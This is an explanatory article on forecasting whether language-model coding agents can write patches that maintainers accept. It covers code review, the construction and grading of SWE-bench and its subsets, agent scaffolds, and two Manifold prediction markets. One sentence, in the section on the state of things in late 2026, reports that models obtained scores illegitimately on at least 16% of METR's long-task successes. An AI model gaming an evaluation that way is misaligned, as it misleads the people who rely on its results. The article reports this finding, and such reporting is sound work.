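# Forecasting whether language models can write software changes that maintainers accept: the evidence up to 2024 and how it held up

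## Code changes, their reviewers and the programs that write them

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Much of the training text is computer code, so the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write code as well as prose. In 2023 and 2024 researchers began to give them whole repair jobs, each consisting of a bug report, the software's code and an instruction to fix the bug. The quality of a fix depends partly on whether it removes the bug, but the people who maintain the software also judge it, and they can reject a change that works.

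Forecasts of how soon models will write changes that maintainers accept have practical uses. They can help a company plan how many programmers it will still need for routine repairs, and help a volunteer-run project estimate how many machine-written changes it will receive. AI companies also use software to build their models, so a model that does the programming could speed up the research behind the next one. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, takes this possibility seriously. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a staff researcher's model for forecasting when AI will do nearly all AI research and development.

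A forecaster predicting on 31 December 2024 what models would be able to do by the end of 2025 would have had a set of test scores, about two years of trend data and a few reports from real projects. Understanding any of this evidence requires knowing how a change gets into a piece of software.

### From a bug report to a merged change

Requests is a library (code that other programs can reuse) for fetching web pages in Python. Every web request includes a method, a short word such as GET that specifies the type of request. In 2014 a user noticed that when a program supplied the method as raw bytes, which Python displays as `b'GET'`, Requests included the `b` and the quotation marks when it converted the method to text. The server did not recognise the resulting method and returned a "404 Not Found" error.

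The user described this in an *issue*, a written bug report or feature request, on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code. The user pointed to the faulty line but was unsure whether the mistake was in requests or in neutronclient, the program that had supplied the bytes.

Whoever takes on an issue edits a copy of the code to produce a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. Excluding tests, the human patch for this bug changed two lines in one file. It replaced the faulty conversion with `to_native_string`, a helper function already in the project, and removed an import that was no longer needed. This patch is small even for a repair. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 accepted changes from 12 popular Python projects to test language models, and the average patch edited 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. The projects averaged 438,000 lines, so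 most of the difficulty can lie in finding the right place to edit.

The author then submits the patch to the project for review as a *pull request*, with a description of what it does. Many projects run their *automatic tests* at this point, which are small programs that call parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. A bug fix usually includes at least one new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The older tests must still pass, or the fix has broken something else.

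After the tests, the change goes to a *maintainer*, someone with authority to accept or reject changes to the project. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, anyone who can read a project's code may comment on a proposed change, and a reviewer marks each review as a comment, an approval or a request for changes. Administrators can make approval a condition of acceptance. If the reviewer requests changes, the author revises the patch and sends it back, sometimes more than once. When the maintainer is satisfied, they *merge* the pull request, which makes it part of the project's main code. The fix for the bytes bug reached users in requests 2.5.0 on 1 December 2014 and takes up one line of the release notes on PyPI (2014), the site from which Python programmers download libraries.

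### What a reviewer looks for

A test shows only that a program gives a particular output for a particular input. Reviewers care about much more, and Google has published an unusually full account of what its reviewers do. Almost every change at the company needs three kinds of approval. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it. An owner of that part of the code agrees that the change belongs there. Someone recognised as proficient in the programming language checks that the code follows the company's style. One person often fills all three roles.

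Google values code review more for keeping code understandable as the software grows than for ensuring correctness, since people read code far more often than they write it. An owner asks whether the change will be hard to maintain, whether it adds to "technical debt" (shortcuts that create extra work later), and whether the team has the expertise to look after it.

The bytes bug shows how ordinary these questions are. One question of scope was whether requests should accept bytes at all or neutronclient should stop sending them. No test can settle that, and the maintainers settled it by merging a fix. A reviewer would also want a new test to keep the bug from returning, and might ask whether the documentation should mention the new behaviour. The requests project also asked contributors to add their names to a file called AUTHORS, and no test of web requests would catch a missing name.

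Google tells its reviewers not to push alternatives out of personal taste, and to approve a change that improves the code rather than wait for a perfect one. But Google has paid reviewers and a uniform process, and it says that practice elsewhere varies widely. Maintainers of different open-source projects could reasonably disagree about the same patch.

### How a language model produces a patch

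A language model writes code the same way it writes other text. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not run the code or check that it works.

The simplest way to get a patch is therefore to ask a model for it once, as Jimenez and colleagues did in 2023. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, the researchers put the issue and those files into a single prompt, and the model wrote the whole patch. It could not open another file or try anything out. Even with room for about 27,000 tokens of code, in almost half the cases the search missed every file that the human fix had changed. Models also struggled with the patch format, and fewer than half of the patches from Claude 2, the best model in the original experiment, could be applied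 to the code. Claude 2 resolved about 2% of the issues.

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. At each turn, the model writes a command, such as a search or an edit. Ordinary software called the *scaffold* runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. This lets the agent look at a file, find it is the wrong one and open another. The scaffold also supplies the tools and instructions and sets how many attempts the model gets.

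In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built an early scaffold of this kind and measured how much it mattered. It showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time, rejected edits that contained syntax errors, and stopped a run once it had cost $4. On the same 2,294 issues, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, resolved 1.3% when asked once and 12.5% as an agent. On a subset of 300, removing the special editing command cut the agent's success rate from 18.0% to 10.3%, with the model unchanged. Scores on these tests therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold, and a forecaster who credits all of a score to the model will misread the trend.

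The two approaches have since become less distinct. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 133 studies and divides the work into stages: understanding the issue, gathering context, locating the code to change, writing the patch and validating it. Some systems take the model through such stages in a fixed order, which costs less and is easier to control. Agents choose their own next step but take more unproductive ones. Many of the strongest systems set a rough order and let the model choose its steps within it.

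### One run, step by step

Yang and colleagues printed a complete run of their agent, with GPT-4 Turbo, on the bytes bug. It took ten commands.

1. The agent read the issue, which names the file `sessions.py`, and searched for that file. There were two copies. It passed over the one in a build folder as a by-product and opened the other.
2. It searched the file for the faulty conversion and jumped to line 428.
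3. It inserted three lines above the conversion: a comment, a check for whether the method is in bytes, and an instruction to decode it to text if so.
4. It wrote a short script that sends a web request with the method `b'GET'`, ran it, and got back the code 200, which means success.
5. It deleted the script and submitted the patch.

The patch passed the project's tests for this bug. Yang and colleagues compared it with the human patch and noticed that the agent had written its own code for what `to_native_string` already does. They commented that ignoring existing helpers could make code harder to maintain. The lapse looks a little worse in the printed run, because the file already imported the helper on line 21, among the first hundred lines the agent saw when it opened the file. A reviewer could well have asked for the helper to be used. The patch also included no new test.

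Step 4 has a subtler gap. The scaffold's instructions were to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and the agent said at the start that it would. It never ran the script on the old code, so the 200 alone does not prove that the edit produced it. Another run, which the researchers used as a worked example for the model, did include this check. It concerned a bug in marshmallow, a Python library for converting data. According to a report preserved in Lightrun's *TimeDelta serialization precision*, a duration of 345 milliseconds came out as 344. The agent's script printed 344 before the edit and 345 after it. Marshmallow's maintainers had fixed the same bug themselves, and they thank the user who reported it in their list of changes, which PyUp reproduces.

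In a third run, the agent worked on a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint was ignoring reminder tags made up only of punctuation, such as "???". The agent changed the rule for where a tag ends, and the tests passed. But its rule differs from the one the maintainers adopted, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may have side effects the existing tests do not catch. Jimenez and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023 when they closely read 11 patches from older models. The models solved the stated problem with little regard for the project's style or existing code, while the human patches often tidied up the surrounding code and prevented later problems.

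These few examples come from models that were surpassed long ago, so they illustrate the flaws but are weak evidence of how often such flaws occur. No maintainer decided whether to accept the agent's patch for the bytes bug, because the project had fixed the bug ten years earlier.

### Completion, assistance and patches written wholly by a model

Programmers use language models in several ways, and figures about one are weak evidence about another. In *code completion*, the model suggests the next few words or lines while a person types, and the person takes or ignores each suggestion. In *AI-assisted work*, a person stays in charge of the change but might ask a model for a function, rewrite half of it, run the tests and submit the result under their own name. If a maintainer merges that pull request, nobody can tell afterwards how much of the credit belongs to the model.

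The forecasting question concerns patches that a model writes entirely. A person supplies the issue, the model makes every edit, and a reviewer is the next person to judge the work. The share of a company's code that AI wrote, for example, does not answer this question, because that share can be high even when people correct every piece before review.

A GitHub user can assign an issue to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, which then opens a pull request. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, the user who assigned the issue cannot approve that pull request, just as authors cannot approve their own. Copilot can also review pull requests, but its approval does not count towards the number a project requires.

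### Where things stand in late 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its February 2026 report, METR noted that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that it would need much longer ones to keep up with the models. By October, the leading models probably had time horizons of 16 hours (two working days) or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a summary of METR's data. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the figure was 3 to 4 hours.

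Professional forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, a researcher who now works at METR published predictions for the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the same researcher called the software predictions much too conservative.

A forecaster in December 2024 had none of these measurements. They also do not settle whether maintainers would accept the changes, because a time horizon counts tasks that pass a scoring procedure. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, a review threw out at least 16% of the runs scored as successes because the model had obtained the score illegitimately.

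## Defining a working contribution so that a forecast can be judged

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if it specifies what would count as success. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, call these specifications *resolution criteria*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, bettors have coined a word for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. Forecasts about software patches carry the same risk, because "the model fixed the bug" can mean at least six different things.

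### Six standards for a patch

From weakest to strongest, the standards are:

1. The patch fits the existing code, and the program still runs.
2. The patch passes the *hidden tests*, automatic checks that the model does not see.
3. A maintainer would merge the patch after editing it.
4. A maintainer would merge the patch exactly as the model submitted it. This is what *mergeable* means when it stands alone.
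5. A maintainer does merge the patch.
6. The project still uses the code months later.

The order is only rough, because maintainers merge some patches after editing them and decline others they would have been happy to merge.

A model's score depends heavily on the standard, and changing the standard can reverse the ranking of two models. When Jimenez and colleagues asked models for a whole patch in one go, 47% of the patches from Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, could be applied to the existing code, but only 3.8% passed the hidden tests. SWE-Llama 13b, which the researchers had trained for this task, did better on the first standard (54%) but worse on the second (0.7%).

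*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between late February and the end of April 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the merged ones, or 46% of the whole set, went in without further changes. A forecast that maintainers would accept more than half of a similar batch would therefore almost certainly be right if "accept" means "merge", but probably wrong if it means "merge as submitted". The 46% also does not measure what a model does alone, since the developers could correct the agent before they opened the pull request.

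Merge status is easy to look up, but it is a poor guide to the quality of both merged and rejected patches. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so a merge does not always mean that somebody judged the code. They also cite a study in which the agent had clearly failed in only 35.7% of rejections. A maintainer might reject a good fix because someone else's arrived first. Passing tests does not reliably predict a maintainer's decision either. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers would reject about half of the agent patches that pass.

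"Still in use" sounds like the most demanding standard, and it is also the hardest to define because the result depends on what is counted. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed the code that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 projects, up to the end of 2025. By then, developers had changed or deleted 24% of the lines from assistants such as Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, and had changed 81% of the files that those pull requests touched. Most of this code was therefore intact if measured by lines but altered if measured by files. Only about 36% of the later changes to agents' code were bug fixes, so a change does not necessarily mean that the code was bad.

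Counting repairs instead of changes still leaves the result dependent on what counts as a repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes within 30 days of a merge. They found that 22.9% of agents' merged pull requests had one if they counted any bug fix that touched one of the same files, but only 4.5% did if they required evidence that the fix repaired that particular change.

Even the choice of statistical method can change the result. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared human code with code from Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer. When they treated every line as independent, they found that Devin's code was changed sooner in 15 of their 22 analyses across projects, but in only 3 once they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

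Of these figures, only the scores of Jimenez and colleagues existed in December 2024. But a forecaster could already have anticipated the problem, because traders were arguing about it on a prediction market.

### A market on small features, resolved YES

Manifold is a website where users bet play money on questions that other users write. The price serves as the crowd's probability that the answer will be YES, and whoever wrote the question normally decides the outcome. In mid-2024 James Grugett, a co-founder of Manifold, posted the question *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, with a deadline of one year. "Us" meant the people who wrote Manifold's code.

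Under the terms, Grugett would write roughly a paragraph describing a change, the agent would open a pull request, and Grugett would review it and leave only a few comments before merging. All of this had to take less than 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably". When a trader asked whether that meant 75%, 90% or 98% of the time, Grugett chose 90%.

The question was modeled on MentatBot, an agent whose makers claimed the highest score on a software engineering benchmark. Grugett had just tried it on Manifold's code, and wrote in a blog post at the time that its pull request looked impressive at first but that almost every change was a little wrong. The agent wrote a helper function but did not call it where it should have, edited some files it should have left alone, and introduced type errors (mismatches between kinds of data) that it could not fix. Grugett still gave a 50% chance that within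 a year a person would be able to guide an AI to build whole features, and a 75% chance within two years.

Traders were more optimistic than that. A copy of the market's page shows that the price on Grugett's question was 72% on 3 January 2025, and by 23 February it had reached 80%. But one trader put the chance at about 30%, reasoning that 90% was a very high bar when the best agents were solving only 20% of the issues in SWE-bench, the test set that Jimenez and colleagues had built. Another did not want to bet much because they expected people's standards to shift at least as much as the technology.

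Some of the terms also changed after betting began. Grugett ruled that people could write general documentation to help the agent, but not detailed steps for the feature in question. By then Grugett was also building a coding agent, first called Manicode and later Codebuff, and a trader objected that this wildly changed the odds. Grugett promised to apply a stricter standard if the tool proved unusually good at Manifold's own code.

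Shortly before the deadline, people working on the site posted examples made with the background agent of Cursor, an AI code editor. One change let moderators delete spam comments. It took a minute to describe, five minutes for the agent to write and five to ten minutes to test, and it altered about 200 lines across nine files. Another change needed two prompts and still contained a type error. A trader called it a failure because more than 30 minutes had passed, and a developer replied that they had just stopped paying attention. The developer who posted the spam example was also the largest holder of YES shares, so one trader asked for someone else to judge.

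On 4 July 2025 Grugett resolved the market YES after a test in which Claude Code built a new agent template for his company's product. He considered Claude Code the best agent other than his own. He wrote that agents now handled small features consistently with a round or two of feedback, but often wrote longer code than an expert would, duplicated existing code or missed a pattern that the project commonly used.

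One trader replied that a template sounded more like a code snippet than a feature, and asked for two or three better examples. Grugett agreed that the answer was not obviously YES, pointed to the spam change, and said there was a case for either outcome.

That seems right. Grugett had a year of experience building coding agents to draw on, which is far more than a single test. But traders could not check that experience, and the test itself is weak evidence of 90% reliability, because an agent that works half the time would pass one trial half the time. Ruling out a success rate below 90% at the usual 5% significance level would take 29 successes in a row. The Cursor examples add a few successes but no count of all the attempts.

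The standard for quality had also changed. In 2024 Grugett told traders that the agent should often do some refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does), and that leaving the code better than before would be a good sign. The duplicated code he described in 2025 would have counted against YES by that standard.

### A market on entry-level coders, resolved NO

Manifold user vluzko created the question *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* and resolved it NO almost four years later, on 6 January 2026. The question was whether an AI could take a task described in ordinary language and do everything that a programmer just out of university does, including editing code, writing tests, submitting pull requests and discussing requirements with managers. The question allowed supporting software and teams of several models.

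The terms listed these steps without saying how well the AI had to perform them. A trader pointed out that somebody could already build a system that performed them badly. The creator answered that the AI had to work as well as an entry-level coder, and that the most straightforward way for the question to resolve YES was for technology companies to start using AI for that work.

A clarification in March 2025 made the question even harder to judge. The creator had remarked that existing AIs could not already replace entry-level coders. An AI-written summary of this remark was then added to the Manifold page, and it excluded models "available at the time of resolution". Taken literally, this rules out every model that could have made the answer YES.

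Traders on Manifold put the chance at 60% on 4 April 2025 and at 67% on 12 July, eight days after Grugett's market resolved YES. By 14 December they had cut it to 25%. Coding agents improved over those months, so the fall probably reflects the approaching deadline and guesses about the creator's standard more than news about what agents could do.

The creator explained the verdict from personal use, saying that the outcome felt "incredibly close" but that it was not yet useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's workload and only review the results. One trader objected that this test differed from the published one. The trader had asked three AI research tools whether Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, met the criteria when run in Claude Code with suitable connections to other software, and all three had answered yes. The creator replied that the intended standard was indifference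 between the AI and a new hire, that traders had had years to ask about it, and that the market price was consistent with the verdict.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because traders on such a market are trying to predict the judge's decision. A low price in December might only show that they had guessed the judge's standard correctly.

Another trader had spent more than $200 trying to get Claude to finish a project that the trader thought any employable junior could do easily. The trader who wanted YES answered that, at a very generous estimate, 80% of recent graduates working as programmers could have finished it in 80 hours. Nobody had specified which junior developer the AI had to match, so the two could not settle the argument with evidence.

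### Why the verdicts differed

Differences in agent quality cannot explain the two outcomes. Both judges based their verdicts on Claude Code, and the one who resolved NO did so six months later, when stronger models were available.

Much of the difference lies in the criteria. Grugett asked about small features and allowed a human to guide the agent, while vluzko asked about a whole job, including conversations with managers, which one trader called a deceptively high bar. An agent could well meet Grugett's criteria but not vluzko's.

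The rest of the difference comes from how the judges read the terms. Grugett read a demanding reliability condition generously, and a different judge following the wording could plausibly have resolved that market NO for lack of evidence of 90% reliability. The entry-level market had a loose list of steps, which vluzko read strictly. A different judge following that wording could plausibly have resolved it YES, because agents could by then go through each step.

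A question writer can avoid disputes over code quality by choosing an outcome that needs no judgement. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* specifies the source of the score and includes a rule for a score that falls exactly between two answers. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* uses a much broader outcome, how long after AI beats certain benchmarks people will stop being hired as software engineers. Both outcomes are easier to settle than code quality, but neither would show whether a maintainer would accept a given patch, because someone has to read the patch to judge that.

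### The running forecast

On 31 December 2024, a forecaster could have avoided most of these disputes with a question like this one:

> What share of small, well-described issues in large open-source Python projects will a public agent fix by the end of 2025 with a first patch that a maintainer would merge unedited?

This forecast, called the *running forecast* here, uses the fourth standard, mergeable as submitted. Its wording leaves some details open, and the table lists them beside the choices made in the two markets.

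| Choice | Grugett's market | Entry-level market | Running forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task size | "Small features" | A junior developer's work | Up to an hour for an engineer who knows the code |
| Project | Manifold's code, though the final test used another project | None named | Large open-source Python projects |
| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated | One submitted patch per issue |
| Human help | A paragraph, a few comments, general documentation | Discussion with managers | The issue and the project's existing files |
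| Judge | The question's author | The question's author | A maintainer of the project |
| Deadline | Early July 2025 | Start of 2026 | Agent writes the patch by 31 December 2025 |
| Denominator | Not stated | None | Every issue in the sample |

A forecaster in 2024 could borrow a definition of task size from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. It describes how professional developers screened issues from SWE-bench and kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. The developers also estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who knew the code. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they put 39% of the 500 at under 15 minutes and another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour. If a small task is one that takes up to an hour, about nine in ten of these issues qualify. The estimates may be somewhat low, since METR found them too optimistic.

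**Project.** Acceptance rates can differ widely between projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems that agents fixed, reports an acceptance rate of 37% where the agent was new to the project and 70% where the project had already merged 20 or more of the agent's pull requests. This gap does not show that familiarity alone wins acceptance, because projects that like an agent's work probably invite more of it. But a forecaster who does not specify the project could defend either rate.

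**Attempts and help.** The "first patch" is the first one the maintainer sees. Before submitting it, the agent may run the project's tests and write several versions, but it must choose between them without help from a person or the hidden tests. Otherwise someone could generate ten patches, use that help to submit the best one, and report a much higher share. A "public agent" is one that outsiders could buy or download by the deadline, and the forecast is judged on the result of the best one.

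The running forecast is about what a maintainer *would* merge, so researchers can ask maintainers to judge patches for old issues that the projects have already fixed. This avoids rejections for reasons unrelated to the code, such as another fix arriving first. However, the maintainer does not face the consequences of the decision and might be more lenient, or stricter, than in real life. If two maintainers disagree about a patch, it counts as half an acceptance.

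The patch has to exist by the end of 2025, but the review can come later, because slow reviews would otherwise make the result unclear. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from agents, of which maintainers had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. Excluding the open ones raises the merge rate to about 77%. Watanabe and colleagues excluded open pull requests from their own study, 54 of the 797 that their search had found. The running forecast keeps every issue in the denominator, including those for which the agent gives up and submits nothing. Otherwise, an agent could raise its success rate by attempting only the easy issues.

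This is a harsh standard, because human programmers also revise their patches after review. Watanabe and colleagues collected a comparison group of human-written pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. Maintainers merged 91.0% of these pull requests, but merged only about 53% of the whole group without changes. The tasks were more varied than small bug fixes, so 53% is not a target for the running forecast, but it suggests that a share well short of 100% could match what people achieve.

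Since the answer is a share, the forecaster should give a range, such as one with an 80% chance of containing the true value. A full probability distribution would also give the chance of any yes-or-no outcome, such as the share exceeding half.

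## How coding benchmarks are built and graded

In December 2024, most of the evidence for the running forecast came from scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Coding benchmarks grade an answer by running tests on it. The forecast is about what maintainers would merge, so a forecaster has to know where the tasks came from and what the tests check before using a score.

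### Short functions and contest problems

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, to measure an early OpenAI model called Codex. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent.) Each problem gives the first line of a function and a short description, often with examples, and the model writes the rest. In one problem, the model must write a function that adds the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the function should add 5 and 7 and return 12. Codex solved this problem in about 17% of its attempts. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because they had trained Codex on code from GitHub, where people had already posted solutions to many published exercises.

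Many earlier benchmarks compared the text of a model's program with a reference solution. This can mislead. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from Codex often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. HumanEval instead runs the program, on an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and accepts any program that passes them all.

For *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 longer problems from websites where programmers practise and compete. The easiest involve tasks like counting the vowels in a text, and the hardest are at the level of programming olympiads. The researchers reserved half the problems for evaluating models, and each of these has an average of 21.2 test cases.

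They reported that GPT-Neo, an open model of the time, passed about 15% of the individual tests on introductory problems but passed every test on only 4% of those problems. The second score is the useful one because a program that passes only some of its tests is still broken.

Passing every test is weak evidence that a program works when there are only two tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 12 GPT-Neo programs that had passed problems with two tests, and found that 8 were wrong. A program can easily pass by guessing when the only possible answers are YES and NO. The researchers put the false-positive rate on these problems at under 1%, but they divided the 8 by nearly all of the 890 problems with two tests, including the many that the model failed. Two thirds of the passing programs were wrong, which is the relevant figure for judging whether a program that passes actually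 works.

### Several attempts at one problem

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can fail a problem once and solve it the next time. Researchers therefore report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated a larger number of attempts, n, counted the c attempts that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

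for each problem, then averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts drawn from the batch all fail.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 pass. For k = 1, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

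Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut of calculating 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, from the observed 30% success rate is biased. If the true chance of success were exactly 30%, five attempts would include a success 83% of the time. But the number of passes in a batch of ten attempts would vary. Averaged over all possible batches, the shortcut gives only about 76%, while the formula gives the correct 83%.

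Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify a correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of them. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved only 44.5%.

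The running forecast allows one submitted patch per issue, so the relevant figure is pass@1.

### From merged pull requests to 2,294 tasks

HumanEval and APPS consist of self-contained programming problems. Repairing existing software also requires finding the faulty code among thousands of files, using the project's own functions, and leaving everything else working.

The gap between HumanEval and SWE-bench scores is very large, at least for small models. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (Ma, An and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for two open models that solved 79% and 84% of HumanEval but only 0.2% and 0.9% of SWE-bench. Much of the difficulty was in finding the code to change. In a system that narrows the search step by step, Deepseek-Coder, the model with the 79% score, found 42% of the files that the human fixes had changed, 19% of the functions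 and 6% of the lines.

Jimenez and colleagues avoided writing problems by hand. They built SWE-bench from work that maintainers had already accepted, in four steps.

1. They started from the most downloaded Python libraries in August 2023 and collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 projects.
2. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue, which authors usually signal with a phrase like "fixes #24", and that also changed the project's tests. This left 11,407.
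3. They split each pull request in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the remaining changes became the *reference patch*, the human fix that the project merged. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but neither of these parts.
4. They ran the tests without the reference patch and then with it, and kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also removed tasks that would not install, and tried to remove those whose tests call a function that the reference patch had introduced, because a model cannot be expected to guess its name.

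About one pull request in 40 passed the selection, leaving 2,294 tasks. The selection is useful to a forecaster because every task is a real request for which the project accepted at least one solution. But it excludes fixes that came without tests and issues that the maintainers declined to act on. The number of tasks also varies widely between projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850, while Flask, a smaller one, supplied 11.

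### A task and its grade

One task comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported that HuberRegressor, a tool that fits a line to data while limiting the influence of outliers, crashed when given true-or-false values as input. The user expected it to convert them to numbers, as the library's ordinary line-fitting tool does.

Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the issue and the code that the human fix had changed, so it did not have to find that code itself. Claude 2 added a small function that converts true-or-false values to decimal numbers, and a call to that function before the fitting begins.

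To grade the patch, a program restores the project to its state before the human fix, installs it, adds the hidden tests and applies the model's patch. If the patch is malformed, the program tries to repair it, for example by recalculating its line numbers, and scores it zero if that fails. Once the patch is applied, the program runs the test files that the original pull request changed.

In this case one test, `test_huber_bool`, checked for the reported bug and had to change from failing to passing. Nine other tests covered behaviour that already worked, and these had to keep passing. All ten passed, so the task counted as resolved.

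The reference patch is simpler. The fitting code already called a function that checks its input, and the human author passed that function an extra argument specifying which kind of number to produce. Jimenez and colleagues commented that Claude 2's version could be more efficient and might make the code's style and organisation less consistent. A maintainer might well have asked for the shorter fix, but both patches get the same grade.

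The tests are better at catching mistakes in behaviour. In a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it act as though a setting were always on. One of the tests ran Sphinx with the setting off, and the patch failed.

A patch gets no partial credit. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the files that needed editing, Claude 2 produced 1,078 patches that could be applied. Of these, 110 resolved the issue completely, and another 26 passed every test for the reported problem but broke something that had worked before. Most of the patches passed no test for the problem; 471 of these did no detectable damage, and 436 also broke existing behaviour. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the patch passes all the hidden tests, so only the 110 count as successes. Tasks for which the model submits nothing count as failures, both in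 the pass rate and in the running forecast.

Grading also depends on software that extracts the test results from the printed output. According to *UTBoost* (2025), a study of SWE-bench's evaluation, each project has its own handwritten program for this, averaging 23 lines. SWE-bench treats a missing result as a failure, so a correct patch can fail if the program misreads a line.

### Lite and Verified

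Running an agent on all 2,294 tasks is slow and expensive, so the SWE-bench team published a subset of 300, called Lite. The SWE-bench website lists the selection rules. The issue must contain at least 40 words and no images or external links. The reference patch must edit a single existing file in no more than three places, and the tests must not check the wording of error messages. The team drew the 300 at random from the tasks that met these rules.

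These rules made Lite easier than the full benchmark. On 5 August 2024 the best agents scored 43% on Lite and 20% on the full set, so a forecaster who mixed the two in one trend line could mistake a change of benchmark for progress. Some of the rules depend on the reference patch, which does not yet exist for a new issue. Maintainers therefore cannot tell which of their open issues the Lite score applies to.

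OpenAI addressed a different problem, that many tasks were unfair. In the issue for one task from scikit-learn, a user asks why a function ignores one of its options. The hidden test requires a warning whose exact wording the maintainers agreed on while discussing the fix, and an agent never sees that discussion.

To find such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python and had passed a trial exercise. They reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the full set. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings on each question, and removed the task if either was 2 or 3 or if a developer had reported another serious problem.

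The review removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers had objected to the issue description for 38.3% of tasks and to the tests for 61.1%, with some overlap. About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI selected 500 of them, keeping as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random. It published the set in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

A typical remaining task comes from SymPy, an algebra library. The issue describes how the function `kernS` crashes when a user gives it the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test runs that example and checks the result, so any correct fix will pass.

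Because a single objection was enough to remove a task, OpenAI expected to lose some fair ones, and its own scores suggest that it did. With the best openly available scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. If the 500 tasks in Verified are representative of all the tasks that passed review, GPT-4o must have resolved roughly 8% of the removed tasks. That rate is far lower than on Verified, but it would have been close to zero if all the removed tasks had been impossible.

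The review also shifted the mix toward shorter tasks. The developers estimated that about 22% of the 1,699 original tasks, or roughly 380, would take more than an hour. Only 45 of these are in Verified, even though OpenAI tried to keep them. Longer tasks were evidently much more likely to have a vague description or unfair tests. The shift does not account for all of GPT-4o's improvement, because OpenAI also found higher scores on Verified among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones.

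### What the 500 tasks demand

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain's June 2025 report for Epoch AI, examines the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI had released the tasks and the developers' labels in August 2024, so a forecaster could have done much of the same counting that year.

Most of the tasks need very little code. The reference patches change an average of 5 lines for tasks that the developers estimated would take less than 15 minutes, 14 lines for tasks estimated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for tasks estimated at one to four hours. Without the three tasks estimated at more than four hours, the average is about 13 lines, compared with 32.8 for the full benchmark.

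Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring. Small bugs were more likely to be included because a pull request had to include tests to qualify, and human reviewers then removed issues without a clear scope. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a model can make routine repairs but weak evidence that it can design something new.

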